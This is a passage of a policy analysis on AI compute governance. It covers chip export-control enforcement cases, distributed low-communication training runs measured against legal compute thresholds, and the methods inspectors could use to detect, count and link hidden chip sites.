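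On 23 November 2026, BIS put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List, which restricts trade with them but doesn't prove a crime. BIS cited a "significant risk" that they could divert chips, according to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*. The other six include Megaspeed's owner, Swiftdata, and Speedmatrix, as well as Apex Enterprise Solutions, which Fakti.bg's *Nvidia scandal widens* identifies as an Alibaba subsidiary. Alibaba calls its inclusion a mistake.

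BIS had to name the companies one by one because it had suspended the affiliates rule. The six others are in Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia, so PT Megaspeed International, whose "PT" prefix is that of an Indonesian company, is apparently not among them. Under the affiliates rule, the listing would have covered it automatically if the listed companies owned at least half of it. The gap matters less for advanced chips than it would have a month earlier, because BIS now requires a license to send them to Indonesia and four other countries, as MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* reports. Companies whose ultimate parent is in the United States are exempt.

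### A rack in Shanghai

Four days after the listing, Bloomberg reported that restricted chips were in a Shanghai data center linked to Megaspeed's founder. The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* reports that a Chinese company had offered an Nvidia GB300 rack as collateral for a loan of 96 million yuan, and that the lender's filing gave the serial number. Reporters entered the number into a public warranty database, which identified the manufacturer as Gigabyte, a Taiwanese company. Shipping this model to China without a US license is illegal. Gigabyte says it shipped the racks to Malaysia under an export license, according to EconoTimes' *Gigabyte Says Blackwell Racks Were Shipped to Malaysia Under an Export License* (2026), which would mean that somebody moved the rack afterwards.

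Bloomberg has no evidence that Megaspeed diverted the equipment. The company that borrowed against the rack says it is one of Megaspeed's service providers. A second company at the site, Shanghai Kezhan, described a server with similar chips in its own loan documents. Megaspeed's original parent, a Chinese gaming company, has held 16.7% of Kezhan through a subsidiary since 2024. NeXPower, a Tokyo company, ultimately owns the other 83.3%.

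The Chinese news outlet Caixin reports that Megaspeed's founder controls NeXPower, but Bloomberg couldn't confirm this. Staff at NeXPower's registered address shut the door on reporters, and the director's registered home appeared to be empty. This is a common way for an ownership test to fail. The percentages are exact, but they lead to a company whose owner is unknown, so a regulator couldn't tell whether to count Kezhan together with anyone else.

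### Two cases with clearer allegations

In July 2025, Cadence, a US maker of chip-design software, pleaded guilty, admitted to 61 export violations and accepted combined penalties and forfeitures of $140 million in parallel criminal and civil cases. One of its customers was an alias of China's National University of Defense Technology, which is on the Entity List. According to Miller & Chevalier, Cadence's legal team identified the connection and worked to drop the customer, but the company then exported to another organisation associated with it. The knowledge of Cadence's own staff was central to the case, because BIS had to show that the company had "reason to know" who the customer was.

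In March 2026, prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with smuggling AI servers to China. The charges are unproved. Grunewald cites a report that a company in Bangkok received servers worth at least about $2.5 billion in connection with the case. The servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data center capacity, and Thailand has only a few hundred megawatts in total. An official could make this comparison from sales figures and electricity data, without relying on the buyer's stated plans. The comparison would justify a visit, though it wouldn't prove where the servers went.

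### Was anyone staying below a quantity limit?

There is no evidence in any of these cases that buyers divided their purchases to stay below a quantity limit. Splitting purchases would have gained them nothing, since even one of these chips needed a US license to enter China, and the Diffusion Rule's yearly limits per buyer never took effect. Megaspeed also bought far more than any of the limits discussed so far would have allowed a small buyer. The dispute in the Cadence case was over who the customer was.

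A buyer that promises to keep servers in Malaysia and then sends them to China has made a false end-user declaration. An inspector can prove this by finding one serial number in the wrong country, as the Shanghai rack suggests. To prove threshold splitting, the inspector has to find all the parts, show that they belong together and add them up, even though each part may be where its owner declared. Experience with false declarations is therefore only partial evidence of how well an aggregation clause would work.

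The two problems overlap when one buyer uses several companies. A list of names doesn't prevent either one, because a new company isn't on the list and has no earlier purchases to add up. US law now also has a quantity limit, the ceiling of 12 million TPP on computing for Chinese companies, which a customer could try to stay below by using several companies. There are no cases of this yet.

Case reports are good evidence that a particular method has been used or that a particular record exists, but poor evidence of how common diversion is. The Shanghai filings, for example, show that a lender's paperwork can contain a serial number that leads to the manufacturer. Reporters could trace the rack because its owner borrowed against it, and a company that paid from its own funds would have left no such filing. Shanghai Kezhan also disclosed 32 servers with H200 chips, but they are harder to trace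 because it gave no serial numbers.

Counts of prosecutions have the same weakness. The Department of Justice reports 17 defendants charged in six semiconductor smuggling investigations under the Trump administration, a count that includes only cases investigators found and chose to pursue. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million advanced Nvidia chips had reached China by the end of 2025, according to The Blaze's *Nvidia scandal gets crazier* (2026). The upper figure is more than five times the lower, so nobody knows even roughly what share of these chips the known cases cover.

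### Small arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates

US arms sales are a rare case in which someone has counted the deals that fell below a government reporting threshold. The Arms Export Control Act requires the executive branch to notify Congress of large sales before they go ahead. For countries such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, the thresholds are $14 million for major defense equipment and $50 million for other arms and services. They apply to each proposed sale or license, not to a country's total for the year.

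In August 2020, the State Department's inspector general reported that the department had approved 4,221 arms transfers to the two countries below the notification thresholds since January 2017. Their estimated total value was $11.2 billion, an average of about $2.7 million each. Congress therefore received no advance notice of sales that together were worth hundreds of times the higher threshold.

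The inspector general did not report finding that officials had deliberately divided larger sales. The average is less than a fifth of the lower threshold, which is more typical of many small orders than of large orders cut to fit just below it. However, the average could be this low even if a group of sales were at $13.9 million. To test for division, an investigator would need the value of every transfer and a way to tell which ones belonged to the same project.

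The inspector general's review mainly concerned the emergency certification that Secretary of State Mike Pompeo used in 2019 to complete 22 larger sales without the usual congressional review. In public, the department emphasised the inspector general's conclusion that the certification had followed the law. That conclusion did not address whether Congress should be able to see the smaller sales as a whole.

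Applying the threshold to each country's yearly total would have given Congress that view, but it would also have required notices for most of the 4,221 transfers. At the average value, 19 transfers would have reached $50 million, and every later one that year would have needed its own notice. Congress would then have had the same problem as investigators who receive millions of cash reports. A single yearly statement of the total would have given it nearly as much information.

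### When the state keeps the register

The inspector general could produce a total because the office belongs to the same government and can read the department's files. A foreign government that suspected the United States of dividing its sales couldn't have made the same count. The other parties to an AI treaty would usually lack such access too.

Ownership tests also become much weaker when a state is hiding something. A private evader has to find real people willing to appear as owners, register its companies with an office it doesn't control, and keep its bank from asking questions. A state can register ten data center companies under ten unrelated names, certify that each entry is correct, and stop its banks and registry from answering foreign inquiries. The percentages would then add up correctly under any 50 percent rule but wouldn't show who actually owns the companies.

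The Shanghai case is a mild example of this dependence. Reporters traced the owners and the rack partly through Chinese company data and lenders' filings with Chinese regulators. The Straits Times notes that some of the lenders had government ties and knew they were lending against restricted equipment. Outsiders learned of it because the records were still available, and a government could make such records unavailable.

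Inspectors would do better to rely on records that the suspected state doesn't keep. In the Megaspeed case, Malaysian import data contradicted the impression left by an American company's sales ban, and a warranty database open to anyone identified a rack in Shanghai. A treaty could require chip makers and exporting countries to share serial numbers and shipment totals with all parties, so that a state's declaration could be compared with what others had sent it. Because the comparison is made by country, it doesn't depend on who owns the companies there. It can't count chips that the state makes itself, and because it gives only a total, it doesn't show whether the chips are in one building or a hundred, or whether they are working together.

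## What experiments show about training across several sites

Distance used to be fairly good evidence that two sets of chips were doing separate work, because developers could hardly train a large model over a slow connection. Experiments since 2023 have weakened that evidence. This affects any aggregation clause that counts chips together when they share a building or a fast cable.

### Why large runs have used one site

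In ordinary training, the chips work through a batch of data, calculate a small improvement to the model's weights, and share it before they start the next batch. They do this several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. No chip can continue until the exchange is complete, so a slow connection would leave expensive hardware idle most of the time.

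Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) works through an extreme case. DeepSeek's V3 model has 671 billion parameters and took about 235,000 updates to train. Over a home connection that uploads 60 megabits per second, a single exchange would take about eight days:

2 × 671 billion parameters × 32 bits ÷ 60 million bits per second ≈ 8 days

The whole run would take about 5,000 years.

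### Many steps between exchanges

Low-communication training makes the exchanges much rarer. Each site starts with the same copy of the model and trains it on its own share of the data for many steps, without contacting the others. The sites then compare their copies with the common starting point and average the changes:

average change = (change at site 1 + … + change at site M) ÷ M

If a weight starts at 1.00 and three sites move it to 1.10, 1.20 and 1.30, the average change is 0.20. The coordinating software applies this change to the shared model, usually with some momentum from earlier rounds, and every site starts the next round from the result. The amount of data the sites exchange falls roughly in proportion to the number of steps they take alone.

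The result differs from that of ordinary training. While the sites work alone, their copies of the model diverge, and a change that improved one copy may work less well in the others. The experiments therefore have to measure how much this lowers the model's quality and whether the effect grows with the number of sites.

Researchers at Google DeepMind introduced the best-known version, DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication), in 2023. Epoch AI reports that it cut the exchanges by a factor of 500 with only a small loss of performance. But *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) points out that the early tests used models of at most 1.1 billion parameters.

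In 2024, the startup Prime Intellect used DiLoCo to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens. Up to 14 groups of machines on different continents trained the model over the internet, using about 6 × 10²² FLOP in total. The groups trained for about 38 minutes at a time and then spent about 8 minutes synchronising, so they were computing 82% of the time.

INTELLECT-1 wasn't a strong model. It scored 32.7% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing gets 25%. Meta's LLaMA-2-7B, which was trained on a single cluster with about 40% more compute, scored 41.7%. However, Epoch AI finds INTELLECT-1 about as capable as a small Qwen model that used a similar amount of compute around the same time. The models in each comparison were trained on different data, so neither comparison isolates the effect of distance between sites.

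### The cost of adding copies

Charles and colleagues at Google compared ordinary training with DiLoCo on models of seven sizes, from 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters. They ran DiLoCo with one, two, four or eight copies of the model, gave each method the same amount of data, and tuned each separately. They then used formulas fitted to these results to choose the settings for models of 4 and 10 billion parameters.

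The main measure in these experiments was loss, which is lower when a model is better at predicting text it hasn't seen. The table shows how DiLoCo's loss differed from that of ordinary training.

| Parameters | Two copies | Four copies | Eight copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | No result reported |

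For every size up to 2.4 billion parameters, each doubling of the number of copies raised the loss. The penalty shrank as the models grew, which favors training large models at several sites, but this trend may not continue. With four copies, the penalty was 0.18% at 4 billion parameters and 0.29% at 10 billion. Charles and colleagues didn't tune those two sizes individually, which may explain the increase.

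Loss falls slowly as compute rises, so even these small percentages correspond to sizable differences in compute. According to the study's formula, doubling both the model's size and its training data, which takes four times the compute, lowers the loss by only about 6%. Epoch AI calculates from the study's results that a developer using eight copies needs about 1.5 times as much compute to reach the same performance as a developer using one.

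Epoch AI then extends this to 10,000 sites and gets a factor of six. The arithmetic is that each eightfold increase in sites multiplies the compute by 1.5, and 10,000 is about 4.4 eightfold increases:

1.5^4.4 ≈ 6

Only the first of those increases is based on measurements. The true factor for thousands of sites could be much higher if the copies drift too far apart, or lower if the penalty keeps shrinking in larger models.

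The study's figures for connection speed come from a simulation. Ordinary training of a model with 405 billion parameters needed about 127 Gbit/s between sites to keep the chips computing half the time. Training with infrequent exchanges needed less than 4 Gbit/s.

### Training that doesn't wait for every site

In the original DiLoCo, all the copies of the model had to wait for the slowest one at each exchange. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) removed this requirement in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*. Their central program collects updates from the groups of chips that are ready and continues without the rest.

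In experiments, models of up to 9 billion parameters that were divided among eight groups scored about the same on benchmarks as models trained in the ordinary way. A model with 5 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, averaged 69.8 on text tasks, compared with 70.1 for ordinary training.

The reliability results come from simulated failures. If 1.2 million chips each fail about once a year, one fails about every 26 seconds. The simulated cluster did useful work 58% of the time under ordinary training, even with software that drops failed chips and carries on, and 88% of the time with eight independent groups. The physical experiments used only thousands of chips, so nobody has yet shown this gain on a real cluster as large as the simulated one.

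The eight groups could all be in one building, and a company might divide a run this way just to limit the damage from failures. Moving one group to another city should then require much less change than in ordinary training.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a general guide to the field, describes a test over real distances, in which a model with 12 billion parameters was trained with Decoupled DiLoCo across four regions of the United States. It reports that the connections ran at 2 to 5 Gbit/s and that benchmark scores matched those of training in a single data center. It doesn't report how many tokens the model was trained on, so the run can't be compared with a compute threshold.

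### Covenant-72B

Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe a much larger run over the ordinary internet. The model has 72.7 billion parameters and trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. By the usual approximation, that took:

6 × 72.7 billion × 1.1 trillion ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP

In March 2026, they called it the largest collaborative run of its kind, in both compute and model size. The claim about compute depends on the estimates, because Epoch AI's range for earlier internet runs went up to about 6 × 10²³.

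Anyone with suitable machines could join without approval. Software scored each participant's updates, partly by checking whether they improved the model, and accepted updates from at most 20 participants per round. Participants trained for 20 minutes at a time and then took about 70 seconds to exchange updates, so they spent about 94.5% of the time computing. That share was higher than in INTELLECT-1, even though the model was seven times as large.

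Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, slightly above two models trained in central clusters, LLaMA-2-70B (65.6%) and LLM360's K2 (65.5%). On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, it scored 80.6%, below LLaMA-2-70B's 84.3% and K2's 82.9%. LLaMA-2-70B had almost twice as much training data as Covenant-72B.

This is good evidence that a large model can learn well over the internet, but it doesn't show that training across distant sites has no drawbacks. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the models differ in data and training methods. A final phase on higher-quality data raised Covenant's MMLU score from 62.5% to 67.1%, so the choice of data alone made a larger difference than the gap between the three models. LLaMA-2-70B also dates from 2023, and a model that matches it is far behind the frontier in 2026.

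The experiment also did not test evasion. Its participants registered on a public blockchain, and the minimum equipment the organisers expected from each was slightly above the MIRI draft's limit for a single set of chips.

### How the runs compare with the thresholds

The table compares the largest runs whose totals are known with three legal thresholds. The totals for the two Google studies use the same approximation as the total for Covenant-72B.

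| Run | Compute (FLOP) | MIRI draft (10²⁴) | EU (10²⁵) | California and New York (10²⁶) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling study, 10 billion parameters | 1.2 × 10²² | 1.2% | 0.12% | 0.012% |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 5 billion parameters | 3 × 10²² | 3% | 0.3% | 0.03% |
| INTELLECT-1 | 6 × 10²² | 6% | 0.6% | 0.06% |
| Covenant-72B | 4.8 × 10²³ | 48% | 4.8% | 0.48% |
| Grok 4, a frontier model of 2025 | About 5 × 10²⁶ | 500 times | 50 times | 5 times |

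None of the low-communication runs reaches even the lowest of these thresholds. Covenant-72B used about half the compute of the MIRI draft's limit, which is 48 times the level at which that draft requires reports. But it used about a thousandth of the compute of Grok 4, which Epoch AI considered the largest training run to date in late 2025. Newer frontier models have probably widened the gap.

Some large companies already train across several data centers. Their runs can exceed all of these thresholds, but the companies connect their sites with much faster links than the public internet.

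### Joining large data centers with fiber

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* outlines a hypothetical 10-gigawatt training run spread over 23 sites near existing gas power plants in the eastern United States. The sites would be connected by 4,800 kilometers of dedicated fiber. The run would last about 100 days and use 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, a hundred times as much as Grok 4's training.

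The sites would exchange updates after every batch, as in ordinary training. Each batch would take about five seconds, so a quarter-second exchange would lengthen the run by at most 5%. A signal takes 24 milliseconds to travel the length of the fiber, which leaves most of the quarter-second for sending the data. The connection between neighbouring sites would have to carry 6 million Gbit/s, 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable. Epoch AI estimates the network would cost $410 million, less than 1% of the $90 billion needed to build the data centers.

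Nobody has built such a network, and the estimate leaves out some obstacles, such as the time needed to get permits in many states. The closest test it cites is much smaller. In 2025, Nvidia tried training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart.

A network like this would be fairly easy to cover with an aggregation clause. Its connections are 240,000 times as fast as the 25 Gbit/s required by the MIRI draft's test, and even its smallest site would exceed the capacity threshold in the revoked Executive Order 14110.

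### How far internet training could grow

Training over the public internet started from a very small base, but Epoch AI finds that the compute used in the largest runs has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020. Compute for frontier training has recently grown about fivefold a year. If both trends continued, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years.

However, legal thresholds are fixed, so internet runs could exceed them long before reaching the frontier. If they grew 20-fold a year from Covenant-72B's total, they would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in about three months, 10²⁵ in a year and 10²⁶ in less than two years. This is only an extrapolation, and Covenant-72B was no larger than the top of Epoch AI's range for earlier runs.

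How much hardware organisers can attract may matter more than the trend. At its peak, Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, could perform about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, twice the EU's threshold. The equipment that runs Bitcoin is worth about $30 billion, and a similar investment in AI chips could support a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch AI uses these two cases to estimate that today's networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000. The range is wide because nobody knows whether volunteers or investors would support AI training on the same scale.

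Epoch AI concludes that training over the internet could technically reach frontier scale, but that projects are unlikely to gather enough chips to do so this decade. Rahman (2026) warns in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that new methods could let developers train at frontier scale on scattered hardware, outside the registration rules for large clusters, and recommends countermeasures.

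### Why large sites keep an advantage

Most developers have good reasons to keep their chips together. Long-distance links can fail, and a run across several sites needs more complicated software to schedule the work and recover from errors. Building at several sites also means dealing with several permitting authorities and finding skilled workers in each place. Epoch AI adds that a scattered network can run only the training methods that suit its connections, while a large campus can run any. If the next important method needs constant communication, the owner of a scattered network will be at a disadvantage.

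Epoch AI expects companies to build the largest single sites they can power and to connect several sites only when they can't get enough electricity for one. Kryś and colleagues expect the largest cloud companies to keep their lead, because these companies can adopt any improvement that volunteer networks discover and have far more chips to use it on.

The reliability argument for training across several sites is less clear than it seems. Douillard and colleagues' simulation suggests that a very large run wastes less time if the developer divides it into independent groups. This is a reason to connect the groups loosely, but not to put them in different cities, where they would also depend on long-distance links.

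The cost of extra compute is a better reason to expect few training runs to be split across sites. A developer using eight sites would need about 50% more compute for the same result, so a company with access to a large data center would rarely choose to split a run. But someone determined to avoid a threshold might accept the expense, so drafters can't rely on cost alone to prevent splitting.

### What a functional test would have to cover

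A shared building and a fast connection are becoming weaker signs that chips serve one training run, so a clause that relies on them also needs a functional test, based on what the chips do together. In the calculation of Covenant-72B's communication time, each participant downloaded at no more than 500 megabits per second, a fiftieth of the speed in the MIRI draft's bandwidth test. But the participants were training one model, so the draft's joint-workload test would count them together. The physical tests are still worth keeping as alternatives, because it is easier to prove that chips meet them.

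A functional test could count sites together if they contribute updates to the same model. It would have to specify the period over which sites are counted, because they may change during a run. At least 70 different participants contributed to Covenant-72B over the whole run, but never more than 20 in one round. A clause that counted only the sites active on the day of an inspection would miss most of the participants.

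The test should also specify whether generating data for a model counts as contributing to it. For INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect coordinated more than 800 machines, many of which produced worked answers that a smaller group of machines then used for reinforcement learning. Kryś and colleagues note that this kind of later training is particularly easy to spread out, although independent tests have cast doubt on whether INTELLECT-2 improved on the model it started from. If the clause covers only machines that calculate updates to the model, it would exclude those that only write answers, which could leave out most of the computation in such a run.

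Unlike DiLoCo, some methods split the model across sites, so no site has to hold a whole copy and a memory limit is less of an obstacle. Epoch AI reports that another startup, Pluralis, has trained a model with 8 billion parameters this way. A functional test should therefore cover sites that hold only part of a model.

Rules that measure whole training runs, such as the EU's, need less revision, because dividing a run among 20 sites doesn't lower its total compute. The US rule of November 2026 is more vulnerable to splitting, because it may not count unrelated data centers together when one customer combines them. Adding a reference to the customer's training run would fix this.

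Drafters still have to choose who must comply. Kryś and colleagues distinguish distributed training, which one organisation coordinates, from decentralised training, in which a community contributes machines without a central coordinator. The law can put the duties for distributed training on the coordinator, who knows which sites take part. In decentralised training, each contributor may know only about its own machines. Kryś and colleagues had found no fully decentralised training system as of mid-2025, and Covenant-72B still had organisers who set the rules for joining. A clause could make such organisers responsible for the total compute and exempt small contributors, such as a volunteer with a single machine, from the duties of a frontier developer.

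## What inspectors can observe

To count separate sets of chips together, an inspector has to show that the sets exist, who holds them, and that they meet the clause's linking test. The evidence for each is different. For example, a satellite image can show a large power supply but not who owns the chips it powers, and a sales record can identify the buyer without showing whether the chips were ever used on the same job as someone else's.

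### Finding sites of different sizes

Large sites are hard to hide mainly because they use so much electricity. One H100 draws about 700 watts, according to Scher and colleagues. The table lists the power for the chips alone, at 700 watts per chip, beside the drafters' opinion of how hard a site of each size would be to find.

| H100s at the site | Power for the chips | The MIRI drafters' judgement |
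|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 70 megawatts | Easy to find |
| 10,000 | 7 megawatts | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 700 kilowatts | Unclear |
| Below 100 | Below 70 kilowatts | May become quite difficult |
| 16 | 11 kilowatts | Likely to be challenging |

The last column is a judgement. The drafters cite no trial in which anyone searched for hidden sites and counted how many they missed.

Sites with more than 10,000 H100s usually cover a lot of ground, have their own electrical substations and give off a distinctive heat signature. The largest need transmission lines like those serving an aluminum smelter, and these lines are visible even in public satellite images. Inspectors can't always tell a data center from a smelter in an image, so Scher and colleagues suggest that they might visit all the smelters. These signs don't help inspectors find sixteen H100s, which draw about as much power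 as a home charger for an electric car.

Power use is also poor evidence of what the chips are doing. Ansari gives the example of BLOOM, a large language model from 2022, whose training consumed about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day. That is an average of 150 kilowatts, or roughly what 210 H100s draw, and the drafters are unsure that anyone would find a site of that size. Ansari adds that power data alone can't distinguish training from a climate simulation, and that no published study reports how often a test based on such data would raise a false alarm.

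Sales records are more useful for small sites, because an invoice for sixteen chips is as easy to read as one for 10,000. Scher and colleagues propose that governments collect several years of records from chip makers, distributors and server manufacturers and compare them with what owners declare. They expect that even classified government projects bought their chips through traceable channels at some point. However, the records show only the first buyer, and the chips may have moved since.

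In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) conclude that inspectors should focus on tracking chips rather than rely on detecting secret data centers. The chip supply chain is narrow and easy to monitor. Covert data centers may be hard to find, and distributed training lets many sites function as one data center.

### Why more sites can help the inspector

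Splitting a large site makes each part harder to find, but it also gives inspectors more parts to find. Suppose there are *n* sites and inspectors find each one independently with probability *p*. They miss any one site with probability 1 − *p*, and they miss all of them with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The probability of finding at least one is therefore:

P = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If someone divides 8,000 H100s among 500 sites of sixteen, and inspectors have only a 1% chance of finding each site, the result is:

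1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%

The comparison with a single site has to account for a larger site being easier to find. If inspectors would have a 90% chance of finding all 8,000 H100s in one building, splitting them among 500 sites makes discovery less likely only if *p* is below about 0.46%. Nobody has measured *p* for sites of this size, so it could be above or below that figure.

Some evasion schemes would need many more sites. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its workshop papers reports Rahman's finding that less than $4 billion of hardware in small nodes could exceed 10²⁶ FLOP. At the mid-2025 price, $4 billion buys about 8,000 sets of sixteen H100s. With that many sites, inspectors who had only a 0.1% chance of finding each one would have a 99.97% chance of finding at least one.

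These figures depend heavily on the assumption that inspectors' chances of finding each site are independent, which may fail because one operator's sites have a lot in common. They may share a supplier, a country whose government won't cooperate, or a type of building that inspectors don't think to visit. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the inspectors' methods work on this operator's sites. If they work, inspectors have a 2% chance of finding each site, and otherwise they find none. The average is still 1% per site, but the chance of finding at least one of the 500 is now only about 50%, because adding sites doesn't help when the methods fail for all of them.

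Once inspectors have found one site, they may also find the others through shared features recorded in, for example, an invoice or a technician's work schedule. Investigators usually uncover networks of shell companies this way.

Finding one site doesn't prove the total across all sites, though. If each site has an independent 1% chance of being found, inspectors should expect to find about five of the 500, with 80 H100s between them. That could be enough under the MIRI draft, because two sets of sixteen exceed its threshold if inspectors can prove that they work together, and the chance of finding at least two is 96%. Under a threshold of 12 million TPP, like the one in the US rule of November 2026, inspectors would need to find 48 linked sets, which is practically impossible at these odds. A low threshold is therefore easier to apply to a partly discovered operation, as long as inspectors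 can prove the link.

A low threshold also makes it harder for inspectors to recognise a relevant site when they find one. Sixteen H100s in a university basement may be legal, so *p* has to be the probability that inspectors both find a site and realise that it may be part of a larger operation.

### Who holds the chips

A chip registry lists each chip with its serial number, owner and location. Chain-of-custody records also show every transfer from the factory to the chip's destruction. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes requiring organisations to declare the large collections of chips they own. It describes a list of individual chips as unnecessary in principle but helpful for checking the declarations.

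Inspectors wouldn't have to check every chip. Baker and colleagues propose tracing random samples, and the detection formula also gives the sample size. If 1% of the chips in a large registry aren't where the owners say they are, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

Independence is a much safer assumption here than for hidden sites, because inspectors choose the sample at random. But sampling reliably detects only large diversions. If sixteen chips are missing from a registry of 100,000, the same sample has less than a 5% chance of revealing the loss. Baker and colleagues suggest exempting users with small quantities, which would save work but exclude the small holdings that an aggregation clause has to add up.

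Registries and inspections don't require new technology. Scher and Thiergart say inspectors could start immediately by visiting data centers, counting the chips and installing cameras to check that declared chips stay there. The obstacle is getting owners and governments to let them in.

Location verification would reduce the need for visits. A chip would respond to signals from servers in known places, and the delay would show the maximum distance between them. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if a response arrives ten milliseconds after the server sends its signal, the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometers away by cable. This can reveal that a chip has left the region where its owner registered it, which is useful for export controls. It can't show whether two chips are in the same building, so it wouldn't be enough to apply the MIRI draft's same-place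 test. Scher and Thiergart consider the low precision an advantage, since an owner might accept a check that reveals only a chip's general location.

Each chip would sign its answers with a secret key, so the check's reliability depends on how well that key is protected. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that chips probably needed better security before governments could depend on the check. A firmware update, perhaps bundled with security patches that owners want anyway, could add simpler tracking to chips already in use, but owners could decline it. Scher and colleagues consider such tracking useful against private owners but not against a determined state.

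Stronger on-chip mechanisms are expected to take longer. Ansari cites a forecast that developing them will take 18 months to four years, and that it will take another four years for enough chips to have them. But Scher and colleagues think technicians could retrofit existing chips within one or two years if governments were already tracking those chips.

Chips sold before tracking begins are the largest gap in any registry. *The Closing Window* judges that new chips would be considerably easier to track than those already sold, because a few factories make nearly all advanced chips. Smuggled chips may have no formal records, and governments that expect restrictions might stockpile chips or refuse to open military sites. The paper points out that a small untracked share can still mean many chips. If inspectors had accounted for 99% of five million H100s, the remaining 50,000 would be enough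 for 3,125 sets of sixteen.

Scher and colleagues propose several ways to recover such chips. Governments could buy them, or offer cheap electricity to owners who move them into monitored facilities. Governments could also buy broken chips at a reduced price so that nobody repairs and reuses them. Police could watch the repair trade and informal resale, and pose as buyers or sellers. These measures would work best on private owners, who respond to money and fear prosecution. A government that had located every chip on its territory would still have to convince its rivals that it had done so.

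### Do the sites work together?

Under the proposal by Baker and colleagues, operators of declared facilities would report the models, data and code they used, along with intermediate results. Inspectors would rerun randomly chosen parts of the work on computers that both sides trust and check whether the results roughly match. They would also use power readings to estimate how much computation the chips had performed, and compare that estimate with the total for all declared jobs. An unexplained excess would suggest that the operator had left some work undeclared.

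These declarations could help with the linking test. If the operator reports that two sites started from the same weights and exchanged updates, it has in effect admitted the link. If it reports unrelated jobs, inspectors need evidence from another source.

Network traffic is the most direct evidence of this kind. Baker and colleagues describe devices that record a random sample of the data passing between servers, so inspectors can compare it with the declared job. A paper summarized by MIRI proposes a device on every cable into or out of a facility. Each device would send a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of each piece of data outside the facility, and inspectors could later ask the owner for the original and check that it matches. If two facilities had these devices, inspectors could in principle test whether data leaving one had arrived at the other. Both proposals need equipment that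 the owner and the inspectors trust, and the most thorough version of Baker and colleagues' devices would require manufacturers to redesign hardware next to the chips.

An on-site check could also compare the models stored at two sites. In the low-communication experiments, every participating site started each round from the same copy of the model, so identical weights could be a sign of joint training. The owners would struggle to explain a match between copies of a half-finished, unpublished model, but a match between copies of a public model might only mean that both sites downloaded it. Inspectors would have to see some of a company's most valuable secrets to make this comparison, or have a trusted computer make it and report only whether the models match.

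Most of these methods work only at sites that inspectors already know about. A hidden site has no declaration and no monitoring device on its cables, so the evidence for a link is weakest at the small, undeclared sites where a splitter would most likely put the chips.

### Recognising training from hardware signals

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, a 2026 study by Robi Rahman and Sabiha Tajdari, tests whether inspectors can recognise training without seeing a company's models, data or code. It uses nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power draw, temperature, memory use and how busy the processor is. Software collects them once a second without slowing the chip.

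Rahman and Tajdari made 1,404 runs on nine Nvidia chip models, from a laptop chip to the B200, totaling about 117 chip-hours. Of these, 867 were training, 352 were inference (running a finished model), and 185 were other work, such as physics simulations and graphics. In 421 of the training runs, they tried to disguise the training as other work. They then trained a classifier, a program that sorts examples into categories, to detect whether a chip was training a model.

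They improved the disguises and the classifier in turn over five rounds. To simulate an evader using a new kind of disguise, they withheld one of 20 families of disguise at a time, trained the classifier on the rest, and tested it on the withheld family.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| All runs together | 98.2% classified correctly |
| New disguises by someone without access to the classifier | 95.2% classified correctly on average |
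| New disguises on machines with several chips | At least 99.6% detected |
| New disguises by someone who had studied an earlier version of the classifier | 43% to 87% detected |

This should keep working because training requires a calculation that inference doesn't. To train on a piece of text, a chip has to run the model and then calculate how to change its weights. The second step takes about twice as much computation as the first, so training uses about three times as much as inference on the same text. An evader can spread out or reduce this extra work, but can't train the model without it.

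The classifier also wrongly flagged 3.06% of the readings from other work as training. Suppose inspectors monitor 1,000 machines, of which ten are secretly training a model. At the study's rates, the classifier would flag nearly all of the ten, but also about 30 of the others, so about three out of four alarms would be false. Longer observation would help if the errors were random, but not if some legitimate job always looked like training. Inspectors could also set a stricter standard for an alarm, but they would then miss more training runs.

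Classifiers built with data from eight of the nine chip models were more than 99% accurate on the ninth, whichever model was left out. But the largest machines in the study had eight chips, and the experiments didn't cover training spread across separate sites. Ansari warns that such classifiers become less accurate when a developer distributes training across several cloud companies.

The classifier's main limit for an aggregation clause is that it can't identify the model being trained. It may return positive results at two sites when one is training a medical model and the other a translation system, so two positives don't show that the sites are connected. Telemetry can narrow a list of suspicious sites, but inspectors would still need network records, model copies or testimony to justify counting the sites together.

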